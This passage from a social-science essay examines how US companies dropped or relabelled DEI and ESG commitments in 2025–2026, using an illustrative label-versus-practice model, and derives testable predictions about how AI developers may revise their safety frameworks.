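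Those two figures overstate the silence. Cooper (2026), in *Action in the Backlash Era*, gives a fuller breakdown of the survey, which she co-wrote. About 40% of the companies had changed nothing and said nothing, while another 32% were openly expanding their programmes. Cooper, a consultant, also relied on public information, so a company that quietly cut a programme it no longer mentioned could still have counted as having changed nothing. When she followed the same companies up to January 2026, the size of each group had barely changed, but 47% of the companies had switched groups.

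### Practices without a written policy

A company can also protect its freedom by never writing the policy down. *Decoupling in a Different Way* (Desai, 2026) examines practices that outsiders can see, where the usual kind of decoupling is difficult. It uses data from police agencies across the United States to study community policing, in which officers work with local residents to prevent crime.

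Agencies that used community policing more were more likely to have a formal policy on it, but this link was weaker for agencies facing competing outside pressures. Desai argues that a written policy raises expectations, so an agency that may need to change course prefers to practise community policing without one. Agencies under conflicting pressures may also find it harder to agree on the wording of a policy. Desai expected powerful outside groups to push agencies towards formal policies as the practice became more common, but the data did not support this.

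Police agencies are not companies, but the imaginary AI developer with the "Biosafety Promise" could likewise have invited the outside biologists before every release without promising to, which would have left it free to stop inviting them.

### A model of label and practice

The illustrative model below uses invented numbers. The firm decides on the label and the practice separately, and all values are in millions of dollars a year.

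A label brings the company a benefit *b*, for example from customers who like it. Somebody may also attack the company because of the label, with probability *p*, and an attack does damage *c*. The company keeps the label if *b* is greater than the expected damage, *pc*. The practice is worth *v* to the company, perhaps because it prevents accidents, and costs *k* to run, so the company keeps it if *v* > *k*.

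| | Practice worth its cost (*v* > *k*) | Practice not worth its cost (*v* < *k*) |
|---|---|---|
| **Label worth the risk (*b* > *pc*)** | The company does the work and publicises it | The company keeps the label without the work, as in policy–practice decoupling |
| **Label not worth the risk (*b* < *pc*)** | The company does the work quietly (strategic silence) | The company gives up both |

Suppose the label brings a benefit of *b* = 3 but has a probability *p* of causing damage of *c* = 20, while the practice itself is worth *v* = 5 and costs *k* = 3. In a friendly political climate, with *p* at 0.05, the expected damage is 0.05 × 20 = 1. That is less than the benefit, so the company keeps the label. If a hostile government raises *p* to 0.4, the expected damage rises to 8 and the company drops the label. The threshold is *p* = 0.15, where the expected damage equals the benefit. The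 company continues the practice in both cases because it is worth more than it costs.

An outsider who sees the company drop the label learns that the label was no longer worth the risk, but learns nothing about *v* or *k*. The company could therefore be in either cell of the bottom row.

### How the practice can fall later

A practice may depend on its public name. A publicly named programme is harder to cut from a budget and can attract staff who care about the work. Falchi and colleagues argue that public commitment helps to motivate effort inside a company. Alison Taylor, a business school professor at New York University, told Trellis that it is very hard to build momentum inside a company that does not set and communicate an ambition. If losing the name cuts the practice's value, *v*, from 5 to 2, the practice is no longer worth its cost of 3, and the company drops it too.

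The evidence for this effect is weak. Falchi and colleagues rely on earlier literature and anecdotes, and Taylor was giving an expert's opinion. The order of events in US annual reports would fit the effect. ECGI's *Staying under the radar* describes politically charged terms declining from 2024 and disclosure becoming less detailed by 2025. However, firms can disclose less about a practice without changing it.

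If the effect is real, the company should decide about the label and the practice together. Suppose *p* is 0.2, so that the expected damage is 4 and the label loses the company 1. A communications department that looked only at the label would drop it. But the label also supports a practice that earns a surplus of 2, so keeping both leaves the company 1 ahead. Dropping the label leads the company to drop the practice too, which leaves it with nothing. With these numbers, the company does better to keep both as long as *p* is below 0.25. If *p* is between 0.15 and 0.25, a company that makes the two decisions in separate departments would lose a practice worth keeping.

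Opponents may also attack the practice itself. In 2025, sixteen Republican-led states attacked the use of renewable energy certificates by Google and other technology companies, according to Trellis. Companies buy these certificates to support claims that they run on renewable electricity. A company that still buys them remains exposed even if it says less about them. Officials may also pursue a programme after a company renames it. In the model, these legal costs raise *k*. If *k* goes from 3 to 6, the company drops a practice worth 5, whether or not it kept the label.

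If the practice declined because it lost its label, a friendlier government might lead the company to restore both the label and the budget. If opponents made the practice itself expensive, the company needs them to stop or a court to protect the practice.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, a company that drops a label loses only the benefit *b*. But staff and customers who liked the label may accuse the company of giving in, so it can face attacks whether it keeps the label or drops it. It may also keep the label for one audience and drop it for another. For example, the hotels that Khan and colleagues studied said little themselves but relied on sustainability ratings from third parties.

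The chance of attack, *p*, also depends on the practice. In the Dow Jones study, the companies most open to a charge of hypocrisy were those whose conduct seemed to contradict the certificate, so a company could lower *p* by behaving better. But if the attackers object to the practice itself, doing more of it could raise *p*.

A company can also scale back a practice without dropping it entirely, by softening a commitment, shortening a test or moving a programme to a smaller team. These changes may take years, because a programme can lose its experienced staff long before anyone formally ends it.

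Finally, the model treats the company as a single decision-maker that knows all five numbers, but managers may disagree, as some did in the companies Crilly and his colleagues studied. A cautious lawyer may also delete a label, and the people who run the programme may learn of it only afterwards.

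## What US companies did with diversity and sustainability pledges

In 2025 the US government turned against two kinds of corporate programme that many investors, customers and staff had encouraged for years. Diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes aim to recruit, promote and keep women, ethnic minorities and other under-represented groups. Environmental, social and governance (ESG) is the investors' term for most of what companies call sustainability. The government's reversal let researchers study how companies respond to pressure to drop a policy, which older research on decoupling hardly covers.

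Changes in wording are easy to count because listed companies file an annual report, the Form 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Researchers have much less data on staff and hiring, and companies rarely publish what they spend on diversity and sustainability programmes.

### Talk and hiring before the backlash

The effect of dropping a diversity pledge depends on how much the pledge had influenced what the company did. In *The Limited Corporate Response to DEI Controversies*, Larcker, McClure and colleagues (2025) studied hiring at companies that had a strong reason to act because news outlets or public agencies had just reported race or sex discrimination there. The sample covered 1,727 listed US companies from 2008 to 2022, of which 315 had at least one such controversy. The hiring data came from Revelio Labs, a firm that compiles online profiles and CVs and estimates each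 person's sex and ethnicity from their name and location. For each company, they compared hiring in the year of a controversy and the next three years with hiring in its other years, allowing for trends in its industry.

Women and non-white people made up 58.9% of new hires at the average company. After a controversy, that share rose by 0.48 percentage points. The rise came mostly in junior jobs, and their share of the most senior hires in the data fell by about one point. Their share of departures also rose, by 0.43 points, so the makeup of the overall workforce changed very little.

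Companies changed what they said about diversity much more. They discussed it 17.6% more in proxy statements (the documents that shareholders receive before a vote), 16.1% more in social responsibility reports and 11.5% more on Twitter. How much more a company discussed diversity had no detectable relation to whom it hired.

Wells Fargo is one of the cases behind these numbers. After its chief executive's remarks caused a public outcry, the bank required managers to interview more diverse candidates for well-paid jobs. Managers evaded the requirement, and shareholders sued when this became public two years later. The evasion is policy–practice decoupling of the kind that Westphal and Zajac found in share buybacks.

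Companies that face discrimination cases are not a random sample, and Larcker and colleagues call their results descriptive. Hiring is also only one part of diversity work, which can include childcare or pay reviews. But an earlier paper, *Diversity Washing* (Baker, Larcker and colleagues, 2024), supports a larger claim in the same direction. It found that some companies talked about diversity far more than the make-up of their staff would suggest. These companies got better ESG ratings and attracted more ESG-minded institutional investors, even though they were more likely to break discrimination law.

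Shareholders as a whole were harder to impress. In the four years after a controversy, a company's shares underperformed comparable shares by roughly 3% a year, but Larcker and colleagues found no significant shortfall at companies that later hired more women and non-white people. Better-run companies may simply have been more likely to make those hires and to have stronger share performance. Still, many companies entered 2025 with diversity language that had little connection to their hiring, and they could delete it without changing much else.

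### What disappeared from annual reports

Lawyers at the firm Orrick counted mentions of diversity in the annual reports of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. In 2024, 97% of the companies disclosed something about diversity and 90% used "DEI" or a similar term, according to Delikat, Goldsmith and Goudy in *Evolving Legal and Regulatory Dynamics for DEI Challenges*. Among the 417 companies that filed between January and March 2026, the figures were 55% and 8%. Even if every other company in the index disclosed something, the 55% would rise only to about 62%.

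Assuming that every company that used the term also counted as disclosing something, the two counts split the index into three groups.

| Annual report | 2024 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses "DEI" or a similar term | 90% | 8% |
| Discusses diversity in other words only | 7% | 47% |
| Discloses nothing about diversity | 3% | 45% |

The share of companies that discuss diversity in other words grew by 40 percentage points, and the share that disclose nothing grew by 42, so relabelling accounts for only about half of the change. Among companies that still wrote about the subject in 2026, 75% used the word "inclusion", 53% used "culture" and 40% used "diversity".

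Some companies seem to have first reworded their diversity disclosures and later removed them. In 2025, 74% of the financial companies in the index substantially revised their disclosures and only 4% removed them, compared with 40% and 19% across the whole index. A year later, the share of financial companies with any diversity disclosure had fallen from 94% to 60%.

*DEI in Transition* (Tonello, 2025) found that a third of the 100 largest companies had deleted the word "equity" from their 2025 reports, and 16% had removed the section on DEI. Information technology companies changed the most, with 78% making substantial adjustments, compared with 31% of health care companies. Tonello attributes the difference to technology companies' greater exposure to political scrutiny and legal risk.

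Companies also disclosed less data. The share of S&P 500 companies that disclosed how many women sat on their boards fell by 30 percentage points in 2025. Politics was one reason, but a federal appeals court had also struck down the Nasdaq stock exchange's rule on board diversity in December 2024, and large investors had relaxed their own expectations.

Disclosure of board oversight of DEI became more common. In the Russell 3000, an index that covers most of the US stock market, 138 companies reported for the first time that a board committee had this role, while 28 stopped reporting it. Tonello sees this as companies embedding the work in their internal governance. But the increase is ambiguous, because a committee that reviews diversity programmes for legal risk may be there to protect them or to decide which ones to end.

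Far fewer companies reported linking executives' pay to diversity goals, and more reported linking it to broader goals such as employee engagement. Changing these goals is closer to a change in practice than changing a heading, because executives learn from a bonus formula what the company will reward. But some of the new goals may reward much the same work.

### Large companies leave an equality index

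The Human Rights Campaign, an LGBTQ+ advocacy group, rates employers on their policies using information that companies submit. Participation among the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, fell from 377 in the 2025 edition to 131 in 2026, according to the organisation's own announcement (Todd, *New HRC Foundation Research Underscores Strength and Strain of Moment*). Total participation stayed at roughly 1,450 (Parisi, 2026, *Human Rights Campaign’s equality index sees a 65% decline in Fortune 500*). The departures were therefore mainly among the largest companies, many of which hold federal contracts, while smaller employers kept up the total.

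In a report quoted in HRD's *DEI goes dark*, the Human Rights Campaign argues that the fall "does not indicate a withdrawal from inclusive policies", because companies still taking part had kept or extended every practice that the index measures. But companies that had cut their programmes had the most reason to stop submitting, so the practices of those that stayed are weak evidence about those that left. Some employers had evidently made cuts that their staff could see. In the organisation's survey of workers, 54% of those at employers that had scaled back diversity efforts reported stigma or bias in the past year, compared with 25% at employers that had kept them.

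Companies can have good reason to leave such an index without changing any policy. When Florida's attorney general sued Starbucks over alleged racial hiring quotas, he cited material from the company's own website in the complaint. If opponents can use a published description of a programme as evidence in court, a cautious lawyer may advise removing the description even if the programme is legal.

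### Jobs, hiring and effort

The number of diversity jobs began to fall well before companies changed their annual reports. According to Revelio Labs' counts, published by the trade news site HR Dive, Russell 3000 companies had roughly 6,000 DEI jobs at the start of 2017 and a little over 13,000 in July 2022. The number then fell to just under 11,000, about 15% below the peak but still far above the 2017 level. In 2024, two years into this decline, nine in ten large companies still used the term in their annual reports.

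Politics may have contributed to that decline, but Donald Trump's return to office cannot have started it. Florida announced a law restricting companies' DEI programmes, the Stop WOKE Act, in December 2021. Briscoe-Tran and Siegel (2025) found that affected companies lost an average of 0.4% to 1.2% of their market value relative to unaffected ones. Companies with more socially minded investors suffered most of the loss, and the others gained. The pattern reversed when a federal court blocked the law in August 2022. Investors thus formed at least two audiences with opposite wishes, and a company's best response depended on which group owned its shares.

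Most people who left DEI jobs changed both employer and occupation. Nearly 40% stayed with their employer in another role, and only 7% continued to work in DEI. Revelio's analysts conclude that companies were redirecting expertise to other departments. That may be true of some companies, but a diversity manager who moves to recruitment may or may not continue the old work there.

If a company renames its "head of DEI" as "head of culture" and changes nothing else, a count of job titles may record one fewer DEI job and one employee who moved to a different role. Some of the decline in DEI jobs could therefore be relabelling, although renaming would not explain the people who left their companies.

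In a survey by Catalyst, a non-profit that promotes women at work, and New York University's Meltzer Center, 51% of federal contractors had reduced their inclusion efforts, while 52% of companies without federal contracts were increasing theirs, according to the news site ESG Dive. This fits Oliver's scheme, which predicts that organisations resist pressure less when they depend on whoever applies it. However, the companies were describing their own efforts. Eight in ten US companies in the same study also remained committed to DEI, so a company could evidently make considerable cuts and still count as committed.

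Hiring is the most useful measure of practice, but Larcker and colleagues' hiring data stop in 2022. They show that before the backlash, companies' hiring differed greatly from what they said about diversity, but not whether companies that deleted their diversity language in 2025 then changed how they hired.

### Enforcement that reached past the label

Renaming a programme protects it only from opponents who object to the old name. From 2025, the federal government also targeted companies' practices.

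The main tool was the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money from anyone who knowingly makes a false statement to obtain federal funds. In January 2025 an executive order required federal contractors to certify that they ran no DEI programmes that broke anti-discrimination law. A contractor that falsely certified this could face a fraud case as well as a discrimination case. In May the Department of Justice started a Civil Rights Fraud Initiative to bring such cases, and it encouraged whistleblowers, who usually receive a share of the money recovered.

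In April 2026, IBM agreed to pay $17,077,043 in the first settlement, according to the Department of Justice's *IBM Pays $17 Million to Resolve Allegations of Discrimination*. The government alleged that IBM had tied executives' bonuses to demographic targets, set race and sex goals for business units, changed interview criteria to produce "diverse interview slates", and restricted some training and mentoring by race and sex. Government Executive (2026) reports that IBM denied the allegations and settled to avoid the cost and uncertainty of a lawsuit.

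IBM had already ended certain DEI programmes, according to HR Brew's *IBM agrees to pay $17 million to settle first False Claims Act* (2026), but this did not protect it because the allegations went back to 2019. A company that deletes a policy from its website remains liable for what it did while the policy was in force, and the old text may even help to prove the case against it.

Officials also warned companies about diversity programmes that used new labels. On 26 February 2026 Andrea Lucas, chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law on workplace discrimination, wrote to the heads of the 500 largest US companies. A footnote in her letter, *Reminder of Title VII Obligations Related to DEI Initiatives* (Lucas, 2026), extends the warning to similar programmes under other labels, "such as Inclusion & Diversity; Belonging; People & Culture; or Opportunity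 & Inclusion". Companies had been adopting much the same words in their annual reports. Lucas added that receiving the letter did not imply that a company had broken the law, and the guidance she attached was not binding.

A second executive order, in March 2026, defined the forbidden conduct without relying on a programme's name. Contractors must accept a clause that bars them from treating people differently by race or ethnicity in hiring, promotion, contracting, access to programmes or the use of resources. The order also covers subcontractors. A company that breaches the clause can lose its contract and its eligibility for future ones. The contract also states that compliance with the clause is material to the government's decision to pay, which makes materiality easier for the government to prove in a fraud case. Agencies were told to make every effort to add the clause to existing contracts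 by 24 July, according to the law firm Ogletree.

Courts may strike down parts of this campaign. The National Law Review's *Federal Contractors Face Uncertainty as Multi-State Coalition Challenges Executive Order* (2026) reports that nineteen state attorneys general and the District of Columbia challenged the second order in June 2026. The government had more success with the first order, since an appeals court lifted an injunction against its certification requirement in February, according to JD Supra's *Fourth Circuit Vacates Preliminary Injunction Against DEI Executive Orders*. Companies also face pressure to keep their diversity programmes. Sixteen state attorneys general have issued guidance defending such programmes, and a company that cuts them may invite traditional discrimination claims.

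In the label-and-practice model, fraud cases make the practice itself riskier, so dropping the label is no longer enough. Companies' deletions fit this model closely. Orrick found large falls in mentions of diverse interview slates, hiring goals and employee resource groups. The government's allegations against IBM included the first two. Mentions of pay equity, which had drawn less attention from officials, held roughly steady. Companies were apparently deleting mentions of practices that could get them sued, as well as words that had become unpopular.

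A company that faces this kind of legal risk has reason both to end its diverse slates and to stop mentioning them. The more seriously officials act against a practice, the more likely it is that deleting a mention of it reflects a real change. But stronger enforcement also makes the deletion more useful to a company that wants to continue the practice quietly.

### Whether keeping a programme cost money

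If companies dropped programmes because keeping them was too expensive, companies that kept them should have done worse financially. Hanna Folsz of Stanford and Jacob Grumbach of the University of California, Berkeley, tested this in *Markets Do Not Punish Firms for Maintaining DEI* in August 2026. They compared S&P 500 companies that kept their commitments after the January 2025 order with companies that rolled them back. Their main measure was abnormal returns, the difference between a share's actual return and the return expected given the market and similar companies. They also compared revenue, which a consumer boycott should reduce.

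The study found no meaningful difference on either measure between companies that kept DEI and those that did not. The average effect on revenue was 0.00, according to HRD's *Turns out, keeping DEI didn't cost companies a thing*. Trump attacked Apple by name after its shareholders rejected an anti-DEI proposal, and Apple's share price dipped slightly that day and then recovered. Some news reports said that companies that kept DEI outperformed the others, which the study did not show.

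Grumbach and Folsz found it hard to tell which companies had kept their programmes. Grumbach told HR Dive that executives contradict one another, and that a company might rename its programme "operational success" but otherwise leave it unchanged. He and Folsz therefore used four measures: executives' statements, the language of annual reports, shareholder votes on diversity proposals, and a database kept by activists.

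Under the strictest of these tests, described in *Posture Is Not Structure* by the diversity consultant effenus, a company had to reaffirm its programmes publicly and show no sign of dissolving them. Only eight companies passed, and within ten weeks three of them had renamed or partly unwound the programmes they had just defended. Under the most generous measure, 54 companies qualified. With only eight companies in a group, the comparison of share returns could miss a fairly large effect, although the revenue figures were much more precise.

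The companies that kept their programmes may have been the ones that expected to avoid harm from doing so. If so, the comparison does not show that the others would have been equally safe if they had kept theirs. Revenue and share returns over this period also do not capture every legal cost, since a fraud case can take years to settle.

Even with these limits, the result makes it harder for companies to argue that the market forced them to retreat. Grumbach thinks they acted on forecasts that turned out to be wrong, or on their own preferences. Both are plausible, but they differ on whether political pressure caused the change. A company that acted out of fear would have kept its programme under a friendlier government, while one that already wanted to end its programme may have used the political climate as an excuse. The two would look the same from outside.

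### Sustainability and "ESG camouflage"

Sustainability programmes faced more diffuse pressure, partly from state governments and lawsuits, and companies seem to have kept more of the substance. Khrystyna Bochkay, Thorsten Sellhorn and Katharina Weiß provide the most direct evidence in a post on ECGI's blog about their study of a large sample of US filings.

Before 2024, companies rarely listed political opposition to ESG as a risk in their annual reports. By 2025 such warnings were a visible part of the reports. Companies mentioned new laws, legal challenges and damage to their reputations, but still reported that investors, customers and regulators wanted sustainability information.

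From 2024 the same companies sharply reduced their use of terms such as "ESG", "net zero" and "DEI" in their annual reports. Instead, they wrote more about human capital management, talent development, energy transition and supply-chain resilience. The change appeared in what they wrote about the environment, their workforce and their strategy.

Many US companies had followed the standards of the Sustainability Accounting Standards Board (SASB), which specify what sustainability information a company in each industry should give investors. After 2023, some dropped this affiliation, and formal use of the standards fell in the United States while it continued to grow elsewhere. Bochkay and her colleagues take this difference as a sign that American companies were responding to American politics.

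The comparison with other countries is the best evidence in this literature that politics caused the US decline, because a worldwide loss of interest in sustainability would have reduced use of the SASB standards everywhere. But Kim notes in *What Sustainability Disclosures Actually Disclose* that new international rules build on those standards, and that some countries are making the rules compulsory. Part of the growth outside the United States may therefore reflect new legal duties, though that would not explain why American companies stopped using standards they had already adopted.

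Bochkay, Sellhorn and Weiß call one possible explanation "ESG camouflage". A company may decide that the label now causes it more trouble than the information does, so it removes the label but continues to tell investors about climate risks or its supply chain. They do not think their evidence settles the matter, because by 2025 companies were also writing less about sustainability, and in particular less about what they were doing. This could be the start of a real retreat or a more thorough form of camouflage.

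Counts of report titles and targets fit the camouflage explanation, at least up to early 2025. The Conference Board (2025), the business research group behind Tonello's figures, found that the share of the 100 largest companies with "ESG" in the title of their sustainability report fell from 40% in 2023 to 25% in 2024. Among the nearly half that had reported by April 2025, the share was 6%. Over almost the same period, the share of S&P 500 companies with a published climate target stayed at 87%. However, many companies were changing their target dates, and few of the executives surveyed were highly confident of meeting their targets.

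Later in 2025, reporting itself declined. *The State of Corporate Sustainability Disclosure 2026* (Delmas, Arzumanov and colleagues, 2026) covers about 540 companies that had been in the S&P 500 at some point since 2020. The share publishing a sustainability report fell by 6.8 percentage points, the first fall in four years of tracking. The share disclosing direct emissions fell from 83% to 74%, and the share disclosing emissions from purchased electricity from 81% to 73%. Both fell by more than the share publishing reports, so some companies must have published a report without the emissions figures.

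Meanwhile, the number of companies with a net-zero target had risen from 118 in 2021 to 248, but 91% of all companies did not publish a plan for changing their business to meet such a target. Even if every published plan belonged to a company with a target, about four in five companies with targets had no published plan. A distant target without a plan takes little effort to keep, which may be one reason why targets lasted longer than reports.

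Some of the gaps had nothing to do with politics. Ingka, which runs most IKEA shops, left most of its supply-chain emissions out of a report because its main supplier was rebuilding its data systems to meet European rules. Ingka explained this publicly. Microsoft's practice moved away from its climate goals for commercial reasons, as building data centres pushed its emissions from suppliers and other indirect sources above their 2020 level.

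Sustainability reports had also started to become vaguer before the backlash. Kim and colleagues used language models to analyse more than 15,000 sustainability documents that over 2,100 US companies published between 1998 and 2023. As more companies began to report, the average report became less specific, contained fewer numbers in its text and used more promotional language. Companies new to reporting were only part of the reason, because those that had reported for years also became less specific. Some of the vagueness that Bochkay and her colleagues saw in 2025 may continue this older trend.

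Kim argues that outsiders can easily see whether a company publishes a report or adopts a named standard, and can embarrass it if it does not. They find it much harder to agree on whether a report is specific enough. Companies therefore adopted the visible features quickly but did little to improve the content. Those features were also easy to attack once the politics changed, which may be why companies dropped them first.

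Membership of a climate alliance is another visible feature. In December 2024 and January 2025, before Trump took office, the six largest US banks left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, whose members had pledged to bring the emissions they finance to net zero by 2050. The asset manager BlackRock also left a net-zero initiative. Membership had not forced the banks to lend less to oil companies, and leaving does not commit them to lend more, so whether leaving changed anything could be judged only from their later loans.

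### Which changed first

In sustainability, companies changed their wording before their disclosures. They were dropping "ESG" from report titles by 2024, then published fewer reports and less emissions data in 2025. They dropped targets last, if at all. One would expect this order if companies first give up whatever is most visible and easiest to give up. It does not show whether they changed their practices next, because a company's emissions depend on investments made years earlier and respond slowly to changes in policy.

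Diversity followed a different order, with DEI jobs peaking in July 2022 and most of the change in annual reports coming in 2025 and early 2026. So for at least one kind of practice, staffing, it is wrong to say that companies change their words first, then their disclosures, then what they do. Many companies may have cut staff while the language was still useful to them, then deleted the language once it became a liability. However, the job counts and text counts cover different groups of companies, so they cannot show how many companies did both.

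Annual reports are also a poor guide to when changes happened. They appear once a year, after lawyers have checked them, so a programme that ended in March may not disappear from the report until the following February. Two changes that appear in the same report could have happened months apart and in either order.

The larger problem, as with the imaginary "Biosafety Promise", is that an edit doesn't show what the company does in practice. A company that deletes its sentence about diverse interview slates may still require them, or may have ended them on legal advice, or its managers may have been evading the requirement for years, as at Wells Fargo. Only shortlists, budgets or interviews with staff from before and after the edit could show which of these happened.

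Companies that stop reporting their policies make later changes harder to check. The Human Rights Campaign can still compare current and past answers from the 131 large companies that submit their policies, but if a company that has left the index cuts its programmes in 2027, the index will not record it.

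## What the theory predicts for AI developers, and what rival explanations predict

A fair test of decoupling theory on AI developers needs predictions fixed in advance. The six below all assume that developers adopted safety policies partly to please governments and the public, and that the US government then became less receptive to such policies.

| Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|
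| 1. Names change first, text next and practice last | Cuts to testing or safety staff that came before any change of name or text |
| 2. Companies report weakened commitments less fully than strengthened ones | Accounts of revisions that identify both equally often |
| 3. Companies that depend most on the hostile audience change most | Equal or larger changes at companies that need little from the government |
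| 4. Companies with opposed audiences write different documents for each | The same promises, equally firm, in every document |
| 5. Companies first cut the practices that outsiders cannot check | Cuts to tests that outsiders take part in, while internal ones continue |
| 6. When the climate turns back, language returns before practice | New tests, staff or delayed releases before any new promises |

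### Where the predictions come from

Developers can be expected to rename a commitment first, soften its wording next and end the test programme behind it last. Renaming takes almost no effort and softer wording needs only a few approvals, but ending a test programme means arguing with the people who run it. Dobbin (2009), in *Inventing Equal Opportunity*, describes a similar pattern after the Reagan administration cut back enforcement of anti-discrimination law in the early 1980s. Personnel experts relabelled "equal opportunity" programmes as "diversity management" and defended them as good for efficiency. Kelly and Dobbin (1998), in *How Affirmative Action Became Diversity Management*, argue that the practices survived because the specialists hired to run them became a constituency for keeping them. A safety team could protect its tests in the same way, for as long as the company keeps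 the team.

Recent evidence from diversity programmes is mixed. Diversity jobs peaked years before companies changed their annual reports, which is not the order the theory predicts. But The Washington Times (2026) reported that federal contractors' cuts to diversity programmes were more limited than they appeared, and in his March 2026 order Trump accused some organisations of hiding the diversity work they still did.

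The prediction about reporting is based on an incentive, since a company gains approval by announcing a stronger promise and risks losing approval by announcing a weaker one. Zhu tests this prediction on AI developers with the *silent revision rate*, the share of material changes that a developer does not identify in its own account of a revision. A change is material if it alters what a commitment requires, not just its wording.

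Companies can report success and failure on climate targets very differently. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed 1,041 companies whose emissions targets ended in 2020. They found that 633 met the target, 88 missed it, and 320 stopped mentioning it without disclosing the result. All twelve companies that issued press releases about the outcome had met their target. The researchers found 78 sustainability reports from companies that had missed theirs, and only 26 of those reports disclosed the failure. Some companies probably dropped a target because they had replaced it with a more ambitious one. But where the researchers could calculate the result of a dropped target, 63% of the companies would have missed it.

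The prediction about dependence comes from Pfeffer and Salancik (1978). *The External Control of Organizations* argues that organisations rely on others for the resources they need to survive. Oliver used the same idea, and it fits the finding that federal contractors were more likely than other companies to report cutting their inclusion efforts. Net-zero targets also grew worldwide in 2025 and rollbacks remained the exception, according to Net Zero Climate's *Net Zero Stocktake 2025* (2025). This fits the prediction too, since many of the governments and companies involved need little from Washington.

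Timing could hide this effect. In the 1960s, military contractors such as Lockheed were the first to adopt equal opportunity measures because they feared losing contracts, but Dobbin found that other employers eventually adopted mostly the same measures, so a comparison made too late would have found no difference. For AI developers, the share of revenue from federal contracts is an obvious measure of dependence on the government, although a company with few contracts may still want export licences or permits for data centres.

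Brunsson's town hall suggests that organisations will write different documents for different audiences. AI developers face an American administration impatient with talk of safety, regulators in California and Europe who require a framework, and staff who may have joined because of the company's promises. But a second document proves little by itself, because the law may require it. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and Zhu notes that the compliance framework's rules on revision follow the California statute almost word for word. Separate documents would support the theory only if they differed in substance, for example if a company made a firm promise to a regulator and a loose one to everyone else on the same subject.

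The idea that companies first cut what outsiders cannot check goes back to Meyer and Rowan, who thought decoupling depended on nobody looking closely. It has some support from Jiang and colleagues, who found that targets disappeared less often at companies whose emissions received more media coverage.

What an organisation cuts first should depend on who checks on it and what they want. The government that wants contractors' diversity programmes gone is also inspecting those programmes. It expects to require data from more than 6,000 contractors a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Agencies Launch Contractor Inquiries to Enforce Anti-DEI Order* (2026). A contractor that wanted to keep its programmes would therefore cut the visible ones first. The people who check on AI developers, such as outside testers and journalists, mostly want more safety work, so the theory predicts that developers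 will first cut the work these people cannot see. Outsiders are least likely to hear about those cuts, so the public record will tend to make this prediction look false even if it is true. For example, an outside biologist knows whether a company has stopped inviting her to test its models, but not whether its internal team had four weeks or four days for its own tests.

Finally, the language of a commitment should return before the practice does, because companies get credit for a promise as soon as they make it. Announcing an emissions target improved a company's environmental ratings and media coverage, while Jiang and colleagues found no significant penalty for missing one. Larcker and colleagues found that companies became about 3% more likely to have a diversity target after discrimination controversies, without a matching change in hiring (reported in HR Grapevine, 2025).

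Fortune (2023) applied the same criticism to the wave of diversity pledges in 2020, citing a study of about 800 federal contractors that found only small gains in diversity. But the study's data ended in 2020, so it cannot show what companies did after making those pledges. Public attention to AI risk rose sharply in September 2026, which may soon provide a better test. Companies might also be slower to make promises this time if they remember the trouble the old ones caused.

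### Learning from experience

Developers wrote their first frameworks with little experience of using one. A threshold that looked precise may prove impossible to test, and a safeguard may turn out to have no effect. A company that never revised its policy would then be following rules it knew to be wrong. Under the Seoul commitments, companies could revise their frameworks as long as they explained the changes.

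If companies revise their commitments because they are learning from experience, they should tighten some and loosen others, and be able to name the test or incident that changed their minds. They would have little reason to hide the loosening. Practice would often change before the written commitment, because staff would discover the problem first. This explanation becomes less believable if a company only ever concludes that its rules were too strict.

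It also assumes that companies have time to learn. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, doubts that institutions can learn to handle AI emergencies by trial and error, as they did in older fields such as nuclear safety, because the possible harm is growing and the time to respond is shrinking. A developer may therefore have to revise its rules before anything goes wrong, so it could have good reasons for the change but no incident to cite.

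### Competition between developers

A company that delays a model for safety reasons bears the losses alone, while everyone shares the benefit, so each developer would prefer its rivals to be the careful ones. Mengesha adds that companies resist written triggers for action because these remove discretion that may be valuable under competitive pressure. He also points to experiments on climate cooperation in which players had to contribute enough to avert a catastrophe. Like AI developers, some players did not know where the threshold for catastrophe lay, and in those games cooperation collapsed even among players who wanted it to succeed.

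On this account, developers would have loosened their frameworks under any president. They would do so after a rival released a strong model or weakened its own policy, starting with the most burdensome promises, such as pausing development. They would not need to hide it, because a company that blames its rivals shifts some of the responsibility onto those rivals. Mengesha notes that Anthropic has openly allowed for lowering its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without such safeguards.

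### Legal drafting

A voluntary promise becomes riskier once a government can enforce it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework. If they materially modify it, they must publish the new version and a justification within thirty days. The EU's code of practice requires its signatories to send regulators each update within five business days. A careful lawyer would respond by changing "will" to "may" and deleting any commitment the company might not meet, while the safety team's work stayed the same.

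American companies have recently done something like this with their diversity programmes. The Government Contractor's *Living With The EO 14173 Certification Requirement For Federal Contractors* (2026) describes how contractors responded when federal contracts began to require certifications about DEI. Many reviewed their programmes under legal privilege, which keeps a lawyer's advice confidential, and some rolled them back.

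For AI developers, though, the legal pressure comes from governments that want more safety. A company that softens its framework because of California's law is reacting to political pressure, but from the opposite side to the one critics usually blame. Evidence from climate targets suggests that such pressure can weaken commitments. In Jiang and colleagues' data, 34% of companies in countries with compulsory environmental disclosure let their targets disappear, compared with 22% elsewhere. The researchers suggest that companies under more pressure to meet a target may lose less by dropping it than by missing it.

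### Structural secrecy

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986 because rubber-like seals called O-rings failed in one of its booster rockets. NASA had seen damage to these seals on earlier flights. A presidential commission reported flawed decisions and broken rules, and most people concluded that managers had knowingly taken a risk in order to launch on time.

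Diane Vaughan began with the same view. In *Theorizing disaster* (2004), she recalls changing her mind when she found in the archives that the supposed violations had followed NASA's own rules. She concluded that the accident resulted from mistake, not misconduct. Engineers had met the damage one flight at a time, often with a repair and several clean launches in between, so it came to seem routine. Information was also lost as it moved up the organisation. The lowest level of review involved thick packages of charts and day-long arguments, while the top level involved two pages and ten minutes. Outside safety regulators rarely inspected and relied on NASA's engineers to tell them what was serious. This structural secrecy hid how serious the damage was, though nobody was concealing it.

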